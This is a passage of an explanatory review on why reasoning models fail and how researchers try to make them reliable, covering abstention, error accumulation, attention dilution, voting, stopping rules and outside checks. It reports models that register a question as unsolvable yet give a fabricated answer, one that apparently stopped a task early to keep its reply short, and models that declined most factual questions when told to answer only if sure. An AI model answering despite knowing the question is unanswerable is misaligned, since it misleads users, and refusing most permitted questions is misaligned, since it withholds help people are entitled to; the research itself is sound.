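| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and most of them abstained less often than the chat models. The exception was o1, which had the highest abstention rate in the table, so long reasoning doesn't have to end in a made-up answer.

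The models that failed had usually flagged the problem in their traces. In 95.5% of its traces, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question could be solved, on average by about the second step. It then went back over the question, guessed what the user meant, and in most cases gave an answer anyway. When asked only for the value of an undefined variable *a*, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. The 95.5% figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for complete problems, since reasoning models express doubt about many things.

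Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found the same pattern across a wider range of questions. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, including ones with false premises or no known answer. They compared two reasoning models with their closest chat models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training covers best.

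They also varied trace length directly, using budget forcing to end s1.1's traces at between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on answerable questions rose with more tokens, while abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat on one set of problems and fell on another. This is better evidence that length matters than Fan and colleagues' token counts, because a missing number can itself make a trace longer. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

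Training is a likely cause. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model that abstains normally gets no reward, while a guess sometimes gets the full reward. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the *Tulu 3* models at successive stages of training and found that abstention got worse after the reinforcement learning stage. Models can also learn the weakness by imitating other models. Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. The model then wrote longer responses and abstained less often on GSM8K problems with a missing number.

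Much of the failure therefore seems to come from how models respond to their own uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable, but their answers often don't reflect this. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention in both kinds of model with a system prompt that described when not to answer, and this rarely led the models to abstain on answerable questions. Such instructions can also make models abstain too often. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer factual questions only if they were sure, both models declined more than 80%.

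## Error accumulation and attention in long computations

A model can fail even on a clearly worded problem with no missing information if the problem takes enough steps. Suppose a model tracks a shop's stock of pens through 1,000 sales and gets each subtraction right 99.9% of the time. A single error makes the final count wrong, and the chance of making none is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general rule. If each of $N$ steps fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and the answer is correct only when every step is, then

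$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

If the model fixes 90% of its slips before they affect the result, only one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and the chance of a correct total rises to about 90%. This assumes that checking never spoils a correct step and catches every kind of error equally well. Both assumptions often fail when a model checks its own work.

Small gains in step accuracy also matter more than they seem to. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around to find the number of steps $H$ that a model with step accuracy $p$ can complete with probability $s$:

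$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At the same chance of success, a model that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693, and one that gets 99.99% right can complete about 6,900. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the last two models.

### Errors that aren't independent

The rule assumes that every step has the same error rate and that a failure at one step doesn't change the odds of failure at another. Without these assumptions, average step accuracy is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is correct. A model that always fails at the same step out of 1,000 has an average step accuracy of 99.9% but never succeeds. A model that fails at every step in one run out of 1,000, and at none in the others, has the same average but succeeds 99.9% of the time.

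Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found something close to the first case in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. They gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The moves that caused trouble differed between models.

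Models were more accurate on the hardest moves when asked for the next eight moves instead of only the next one, perhaps because a bad move leads to visible trouble a few moves later. A method based on this finding let GPT-5.2 solve a 323-move puzzle in 80% of runs, while the one-move method never solved it. Earlier text can therefore help a model recover from mistakes as well as carry them forward.

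Sinha and colleagues found that one error can also make the next more likely. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without a reasoning trace, was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns. The researchers then edited the earlier answers in the conversation to vary how many were wrong. At turn 100, models were less accurate than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, and their accuracy fell further as more of those answers were wrong.

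Reasoning models weren't affected by the earlier mistakes and could do far more additions in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four additions, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

### How accuracy falls with problem size

The clearest measurements of the effect of problem size come from one family of models. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each task had 100 problems at each size, from 2 to 500 items.

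Success fell roughly exponentially with the number of items $n$:

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here $p_0$ is the accuracy at size zero, $p_\infty$ is a floor that may reflect guessing, and $\nu$ sets how slowly accuracy falls. On addition, $\nu$ was 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest. If accuracy starts at 100% and the floor is zero, these values correspond to error rates of about 3.7% and 0.27% per number. The largest model had 47 times as many parameters as the smallest but could handle lists only about 14 times as long. Its correct traces weren't reliably shorter.

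Independent errors would produce an exponential decline, but observing one doesn't prove that the errors were independent. Laber and colleagues compared only exponential curves with different floors, and they counted traces still unfinished at 75,000 tokens as wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fit their data poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying, with about 200,000 prompts. In their account, small internal errors build up with the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. A simple case of their formula, for a task of length $c$ and a noise rate $r$, is

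$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

This curve stays nearly flat and then drops quickly. If accuracy is 63% at length 100, the formula gives 98% at length 50 and 22% at length 200, whereas independent errors would give 80% and 40%. The full formula fitted almost every combination of model and task. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it fitted once the prompt made the model follow a fixed procedure.

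Newer models also lose accuracy as problems grow. *CodeWalk* (2026) tests whether models can work out the running time of a multi-stage program in which each stage's output determines how much work the next stage does. From one stage to ten, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 68.8% to 35.0% and Kimi-K3 from 63.8% to 38.8%. If every stage had an independent 68.8% chance of being right and all ten mattered, GPT-5.6-Sol would have scored about 2%. A mistake about a minor stage may often leave the final answer unchanged. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% with one stage to 3.8% with two, almost entirely because it ran out of time.

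Longer problems usually differ in other ways too. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reports that accuracy fell as deductions got deeper. But the prompts also grew, from about 130 tokens to about 2,500, so the models had more rules and facts to search. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) suggests that this search matters. On its logic problems, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from almost perfect on short proofs to almost zero on long ones, and increasing its reasoning effort barely helped. In every error the researchers traced by hand, the model said a premise was missing when it was in the text.

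### When proof-like traces help

If long computations are fragile, a model might sometimes do better by answering immediately. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested this in *Boule or Baguette?* with more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple claims using words such as "and", "or" and "implies". They trained two versions of existing language models. One wrote out a proof and then judged the statement true or false, and the other gave only the verdict. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

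The loaves in the title stand for the shapes of tasks. A boule, which is round, represents a broad and shallow task, with many different statements that each need few steps, while a baguette represents a narrow and deep one. The deepest set concerned the pigeonhole principle, by which if five pigeons are in four holes, at least two must share a hole. Proofs of such statements in this kind of logic can be extremely long.

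Models that wrote proofs generally did better on the broad tasks, especially the larger ones. On the narrow tasks, models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the pigeonhole statements.

The proof-writing models scored lower in large part because they often failed to finish. They made fewer ordinary mistakes than the direct models but sometimes never reached a verdict, whereas a direct model always gives one. A direct model could also have found a shortcut, such as comparing the numbers of pigeons and holes, so its higher score doesn't show that it reasoned better.

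All these models learned by imitating finished proofs, without reinforcement learning in which to discover their own ways of reasoning. Tong and colleagues warn against assuming that they fully represent systems trained with reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that imitating short proofs doesn't prepare a model to write much longer ones, but weaker evidence about DeepSeek-R1 or the GPT-6 models.

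The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the study, offers another explanation, which is that long traces dilute the information needed for the answer. The explanation comes from the researchers' theory of a much simpler task, in which a small network decides whether one symbol comes before another in a chain. They present the theory as one way the pattern can arise and don't claim it explains the failures on logic.

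### Several unrelated problems in one context

Dilution should also appear when the earlier text has nothing to do with the current problem. Besides scrambling problems, Golikov and colleagues tested this by giving models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt. The prompt said the problems were unrelated and asked for an answer to each, but the researchers scored only the last answer. By the time a model reached the last problem, its context was full of its work on the others.

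All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the last problem in a sequence than on the same problem alone, and accuracy did not clearly fall less for the larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 also declined. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, although the researchers tested the commercial models only on single problems and sequences of four. *Stress Testing Large Reasoning Models*, which also puts several problems in one prompt, reports a 29% drop in accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024.

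The token limit doesn't seem to explain the declines. In one version of their paper, Golikov and colleagues counted replies that hit the limit as correct in the sequence test but wrong for single problems, which should have raised the sequence scores relative to the single-problem scores.

They blame attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. At position $i$, the model compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ for every token so far, and converts the results into weights:

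$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The weights add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so irrelevant tokens always get some of the weight. A token's score is the number inside the exponential. Suppose 100 relevant tokens each score 5 higher than the irrelevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens in the context, the relevant ones get 94% of the weight. With 20,000, they get 43%.

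But a model can offset this dilution by widening the score gap. In the example, raising the gap from 5 to 8 restores the relevant tokens' share to about 94%. Dilution is therefore possible under the formula, but not inevitable.

### Whether attention is the cause

Accuracy on the last problem could fall for reasons other than attention. A model given five problems may reason less about each, confuse a variable in the last problem with one from the first, or have seen few prompts of this kind in training. A better test would block attention to the earlier problems while the model works on the last one. If accuracy returned to its single-problem level, attention to the earlier work would be a cause. If it didn't, the number of problems or the way the model divides its effort would be a more likely cause.

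Golikov and colleagues call the effect a fundamental limitation of standard attention. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro count against this if those models use standard attention, but OpenAI and Google haven't published enough about their designs to show whether they do.

Raju and Netrapalli also attribute errors to attention, but their good fits don't establish this either. A curve with two adjustable parameters can match many declines in accuracy, and a different assumption about how the noise builds up fitted about as well. Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which labels each digit with its place. Using this method, Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt. The labels may have helped Flash attend to the right digits, but the polynomial method also changes the calculation.

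### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that reasoning models fail on long problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks between pegs, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves |
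| Checkers Jumping | Swap two blocks of $n$ pieces along a line | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their agents without leaving an actor among other agents unprotected | 11 moves for $n = 3$ |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary chat models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero.

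The models also wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, until near the size where accuracy collapsed. Their traces then got shorter, even though most were far below the 64,000-token limit. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the models a correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping didn't help, and Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble following logical steps.

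Error accumulation would produce some of this. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a decline that is gradual in the number of moves looks abrupt when plotted against the number of disks. Sinha and colleagues add that the models had followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong, which would explain why supplying the plan made little difference.

The table compares independent errors at 99.9% accuracy per move with Raju and Netrapalli's simple formula, adjusted to give the same result for five disks.

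| Disks | Moves | Success, independent errors | Success, noise threshold | Tokens at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 97% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 5% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.3% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 0.02% | 40,950 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, so a constant error rate would predict a slower decline than the researchers saw. The threshold curve falls about as sharply as the models' accuracy did. Raju and Netrapalli tested the curve on a version of Tower of Hanoi with randomly labeled disks and an algorithm in the prompt, and it fitted the results well.

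Neither curve accounts for all the results. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made an error before the 50th move with twelve. In River Crossing, it could fail by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so few may have appeared in the model's training data.

### Replies and later results

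Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written mostly by Claude Opus, made three main objections. The most damaging was that the test gave models zero on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which cannot be solved with the three-person boat it used. Those scores are invalid, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed the solvable version with three pairs.

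Lawsen also argues that listing every move can exceed a model's output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list is still short, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early could also explain the shorter traces, but one quotation doesn't show how often it happened.

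To support the third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they almost always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise. Still, the result shows that a model can produce a correct method for a puzzle and be unable to write out thousands of moves without a mistake.

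Later models can carry out much longer computations, as GPT-5's 2,100 additions show, but they still have limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, and again reports a sharp collapse in performance on Tower of Hanoi beyond a certain length.

Splitting up the work makes Tower of Hanoi much easier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by giving each move to a separate model call and voting on the result. This works because models rarely get any single move wrong. In Checkers Jumping, where a model can make the same wrong move most of the time, Pushkin and Abbé found that voting on single moves failed on some of the larger boards.

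## Voting, stopping rules, training and outside checks

Researchers have tried four main ways to make reasoning models more reliable. Each fixes some errors and leaves others in place.

| Method | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over several traces | Random slips that differ between runs | Mistakes that most traces share |
| Stopping a trace early | Wasted tokens, and sometimes the loss of a correct answer | Any error made before the stop |
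| Further training | Weak checking, poor recovery, needless reasoning | Errors unlike those in training |
| Checks by outside software | False calculations and invalid steps | A misread question that the check takes over |

### Majority votes

Suppose five independent traces each have a 60% chance of reaching the right answer. A majority needs at least three of them:

$$P(\text{correct majority}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 68\%$$

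When a question has two possible answers, a majority vote over five independent traces is right 68% of the time if each trace is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each trace is right 40% of the time. With 25 traces, the vote is right 85% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second. On a test split evenly between these two kinds of question, voting would leave average accuracy at 50%, however many traces it used.

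Voting improves repeat consistency more. If each run of the pens problem has a 90% chance of ending in the right answer, 69, a vote over five traces is right 99% of the time. The chance of being right eight times in a row is 93% with voting and 43% with single runs. Voting uses five times as many traces.

Voting doesn't help when most traces make the same mistake. A five-trace vote almost always corrects a slip that occurs in 10% of traces, but if a misreading occurs in 95% of them, the vote is right only about once in 1,000 tries. A model's average accuracy therefore doesn't show how much voting will help. A model that averages 60% might have a 60% chance on every question, in which case a five-trace vote raises its accuracy to 68%, or it might always solve the same 60% of questions, in which case voting changes nothing.

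Software usually takes the most common answer (a plurality), even if it has less than half the votes. This helps when wrong answers are scattered. If each of five traces has a 40% chance of being correct and all the wrong answers differ, two correct traces are enough, and the chance of getting at least two is 66%. If all the wrong answers agree, the correct answer needs three votes, and the chance falls to 32%. Plurality voting should therefore work better on problems with open answers than on questions with four options, where wrong traces agree more often by chance.

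### Several traces against one long one

Ghosal and colleagues split a token budget among separate traces and took the most common answer. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting scored up to 22 percentage points higher than a single trace extended with "Wait". That figure matches their results for the 1.5B model on GSM8K, where the extended trace scored 11.8 points below the model's ordinary trace and voting scored 10.1 points above it. More than half of the gap arose because forcing the trace to continue lowered accuracy. Voting used about 41 times as many tokens as a single ordinary trace.

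Voting also requires a token limit high enough for traces to finish. In Zavidnyi and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-4B rarely finished an AIME problem within 8,000 tokens, so splitting a 64,000-token budget into eight equal traces would leave very few answers to count.

### Rules for stopping early

A stopping rule ends a trace once the answer looks settled. Under most rules, software periodically copies the trace so far, makes the model answer from the copy, and uses these trial answers to decide whether to stop. The software has no access to the answer key.

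An answer-agreement rule stops the reasoning when consecutive trial answers match. It can stop too soon, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice before it has finished. For example, if software makes the model answer the pens problem twice before it does the subtraction, both answers may be 84.

A confidence rule stops when the model assigns a high enough probability to its trial answer. A common measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens:

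$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

If the model writes 69 as two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.81, $C$ is about 0.90. A model can be confident in a wrong answer, so the rule's reliability depends on how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy.

Zhou, Rong and Lin replayed published stopping and voting rules on stored traces, 110 from their 1.5B model and 80 from their 7B model. The models had been made to give an answer every 512 tokens, and each of these answers that a rule used added 48 tokens to its total. None of the 44 usable configurations for the 1.5B model or the 21 for the 7B model raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping when two consecutive answers agreed cut the 1.5B model's average token use from 2,808 to 1,625, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.5%. The only statistically significant accuracy gains came from rules that sample several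 traces, which used three to five times as many tokens.

Even an oracle with the answer key added only about two points of accuracy, so there was little to gain. The replay couldn't include confidence rules because the researchers hadn't saved the token probabilities. Two rules meant to run after every reasoning step never stopped a trace at their published settings because the stored answers were about ten times too far apart, and the researchers had to adapt the rules. The result is good evidence against simple agreement rules with widely spaced checks, but not against early stopping in general.

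### Better trade-offs

PUMA, a method from Min and colleagues, combines agreement and confidence with a test of whether the reasoning has started to repeat itself. A small network compares each step with the one before it. When a step looks redundant, PUMA makes the model give a trial answer. It stops the trace if confidence in that answer is above 0.98 and the next redundant step gives the same answer with confidence no more than 0.03 lower. A fallback ends long traces that keep repeating themselves without passing this test, if an earlier trial answer had reasonably high confidence.

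The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks and the change in tokens compared with letting each trace finish. Answer Convergence relies on agreement, DEER on confidence, and Dynasor on both agreement and a test of certainty.

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-Nemotron-8B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Answer Convergence | 35.1% (−82%) | 21.9% (−84%) | 23.2% (−91%) |
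| Dynasor | 45.9% (−37%) | 58.3% (+5%) | 79.7% (−3%) |
| DEER | 57.9% (−22%) | 61.2% (+31%) | 81.3% (−22%) |
| PUMA | 60.2% (−36%) | 64.7% (−20%) | 82.5% (−28%) |

Trial answers can use more tokens than they save. On graduate-level science questions, Llama-Nemotron-8B used more than four times as many tokens with DEER as with its full traces.

PUMA had the highest average accuracy for all three models, but its gains over full traces are weak evidence that it recovers correct answers that full traces lose. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so 60 AIME problems make up two fifths of the score. The 7B model's gain of 2.2 points came entirely from four more correct answers on AIME. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which have far more problems, PUMA scored 0.2 to 2.7 points below full traces for every model in the table. Its token savings are better supported, averaging 26% across five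 models with little change in accuracy.

Another approach lets the trace continue but limits how much of it stays in the model's working memory. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) repeatedly add "Wait", as in budget forcing, and call the text after each "Wait" a thought. Their method, Min-Seek, always keeps the question, the first thought and only the shortest later thought so far. If the later thoughts are 400, 300, 400 and 250 tokens long, Min-Seek keeps the first until the second replaces it, drops the third, and then replaces the second with the fourth.

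On five reasoning tasks with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, Metel and colleagues report higher and steadier accuracy than with budget forcing. This suggests that the accumulated text causes part of the decline in accuracy when "Wait" is added many times. They chose the shortest thought because short traces are more often correct, though that correlation partly reflects easier problems. The method may also work simply because a model given only its first attempt and one short review has less text that could lead it away from its first answer.

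Users of the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models can vote over repeated calls, but they can't apply these stopping rules themselves, because the rules need access to the trace while the model is writing it.

### Training on corrupted traces

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues corrupt the training traces on purpose in a method they call guided adversarial self-play:

1. They keep only training problems that the model solves on all four of four attempts, so that later failures come from the corruption and not from the problem's difficulty.
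2. They take a correct trace and cut it at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length.
3. The same model, prompted to act as a "polluter", rewrites the next 10% or so of the trace into plausible but misleading text.
4. The model continues from the corrupted trace with its normal prompt. It earns a reward if the final answer is right, and the polluter earns one if the answer is wrong.
5. Training alternates between the two roles, so the corruptions get harder as the model gets better at recovering.

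At first, the model almost never recovers. If every attempt in a group fails, each reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The "guided" part of the method solves this problem. The researchers show the model the clean and corrupted passages side by side and have it write a short repair. They then train it to produce that repair from the corrupted passage alone.

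The recovery test used corruptions that GPT-5 wrote for GSM8K problems the model being tested had solved on all four attempts. The last column shows how often a model corrected its own wrong answer when prompted to revise it.

| Model | Recovery before training | Self-play, no repairs | With GPT-5's repairs | With the model's own repairs | Own errors corrected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
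| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 95.6% | 0.2%, 6.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 56.0% | 98.6% | 0.2%, 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 61.4% | 98.2% | 2.3%, 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 66.9% | 98.7% | 4.2%, 10.7% |

The models' own repairs worked much better than GPT-5's. The researchers think this is because a model learns more from text it already assigns a fairly high probability, and the smaller models assigned lower probabilities to GPT-5's repairs.

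After training, the models recovered from nearly all of the planted errors but corrected at most about a tenth of their own. The two tests differ in difficulty, because a model's own errors occur on problems it has just failed. Still, the gap shows that a high recovery score on planted errors is weak evidence that a model can correct its ordinary mistakes.

Some of the other gains look inflated by low starting scores. On reworded versions of CommonsenseQA questions that Qwen3-8B had reliably solved, its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 96.3%. The starting score is about what guessing among the test's five options would give, and far below what other studies find after ordinary rewording. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on unaltered GSM8K problems rose from 58.7% to 70.3%, but Ghosal and colleagues measured 82.2% for the same model without this training. The prompts or answer formats may have lowered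 the initial scores, and training may have fixed that as well as improving the reasoning.

### Training models to judge answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for judging solutions. In each round, the model attempted a set of problems and a program marked the answers. The researchers discarded problems that the model never solved and chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The model then received a problem with one of its own answers and earned a reward if it correctly judged whether the answer was right.

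They compared this with ordinary training on correct answers, using three Qwen2.5 chat models and 1,000 training steps for each method. Accuracy and token counts are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns show how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, solve | Tokens, judge | Judgments correct, solve | Judgments correct, judge |
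|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and gave shorter responses. At 7B, the model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve, but scored 11.7% against 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 7B model the best average, 40.3%.

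Chen and colleagues conclude that when models learn to solve problems, their ability to judge answers doesn't improve to match. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but the 7B model's score on the judging test rose from 64.5% to 68.8% after training to solve problems, almost as much as after training to judge. Larger models may have less need for separate training in judging, though the study tested none above 7 billion parameters.

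Adding a model's verdicts on its own answers can also improve a vote, but only if the model judges well enough. The version of the 1.5B model trained to judge gained 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench when its verdicts were added to the vote. For the other versions, adding verdicts mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy, by as much as 3.6 points on one benchmark.

### Credit for parts of a trace

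GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, gives every step in a trace the same advantage. If a trace on the pens problem reaches 69 but ends with 84, GRPO discourages both the steps that led to 69 and the steps that replaced it with 84. It encourages all five checks if the trace reaches 69 and then checks it five times.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among the parts of a reasoning trace using the answers that the model states along the way. Its method, DASH, splits the trace at each stated answer and compares that answer with the answer key. Training encourages segments that end in a correct answer and discourages those that end in a wrong one. Each further confirmation of the same correct answer earns less credit. A trace that reaches the correct answer but then abandons it gets a small partial reward, which shrinks as the reasoning after that point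 gets longer.

DASH raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.95% with GRPO to 57.48%. With Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that corrects a length bias, it raised accuracy from 58.13% to 59.45%. Lee and colleagues say that correct answers were lost most often on AIME 2025, so DASH should have helped most there. On that test, it scored 1.8 points above GRPO but 2.8 points below Dr. GRPO.

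In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) mainly try to reduce unnecessary reasoning. They found that early in training, successful traces returned to their answers slightly more often than unsuccessful traces on the same problem. GRPO then reinforced this behavior along with the correct answers.

The method finds the first sentence in the trace at which software can extract a correct answer. From there, it looks for a point where the model can finish with the same answer, deletes the later reasoning, and has the model write a new final reply. The shortened trace scores 1, a correct original scores 0, and a wrong trace scores −1. When training penalizes the original, it ignores the opening that the two traces share, so the model isn't discouraged from the reasoning that found the answer.

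This training cut reasoning tokens by 22% to 28% on three Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Average accuracy over mathematics, science and coding tests rose by 0.4 and 0.2 points for the two smaller models and fell by 1.0 point for the largest. A simple length penalty cut reasoning tokens by only 2% to 6%. Wei and colleagues found that most of the reduction was in text after the first correct answer, which suggests that training removed mainly confirmatory checks.

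Both methods need an answer key during training, so they work best on problems that software can check automatically. The trained model has no answer key in use, and it may stop just as promptly after a wrong answer as after a right one.

### Running the calculations as code

A model that checks its own work may repeat its mistake, but a computer that runs 7 × 12 gets 84 whatever answer the model wrote. Code also avoids accumulating small errors, so a short program can correctly list all 32,767 moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

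*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to ordinary reasoning traces. A language model first lists the question's facts and constraints without seeing the trace, because it might otherwise leave out a constraint that the trace had violated. A model then translates the trace into steps that declare which earlier facts they use. Software runs the calculations, looks for steps that rely on something not yet established, and tests any constraints written as code. If a step fails, the system returns the specific error to the model that wrote the trace, which then revises its reasoning.

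In the pens problem, this would catch 7 × 12 = 82. It might also catch a trace that used boxes of 10, because the separate list of facts would give 12 pens per box. But software can't check whether a correct calculation, such as 16 × 3 in the duck-egg problem, belongs in the solution. Zhong and colleagues leave that judgment to a language model, which examines one step at a time. They report higher accuracy on competition mathematics, robot planning and questions about family relationships. However, the language model's judgments can still fail in the same ways as a model's checks of its own trace.

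### Formal proof checking

A proof assistant such as Lean checks the logic as well as the arithmetic. Someone writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the system's rules.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a formal version for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is computationally hard in general. Because Lean can check the formal proof, mathematicians don't have to rely on the model's own check of each step.

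But a checker guarantees only the formal statement it is given. If a model misreads the pens problem and writes 7 × 10 − 15 = 55, Lean will accept a proof of that equation, because it is true. Formal definitions can also differ from everyday meanings. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so Lean accepts 12 − 15 = 0. Someone who used this subtraction to work out whether Mara had enough pens could draw the wrong conclusion from a valid proof.

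Experts can compare the formal statement of a famous conjecture with the version they already know, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Everyday questions rarely come with a formal version. If the same model translates and solves the question, one misreading can affect both the answer and the statement that Lean checks. Zhong and colleagues add that full formalization takes expert knowledge and is often impractical when a problem's conditions are in ordinary language.
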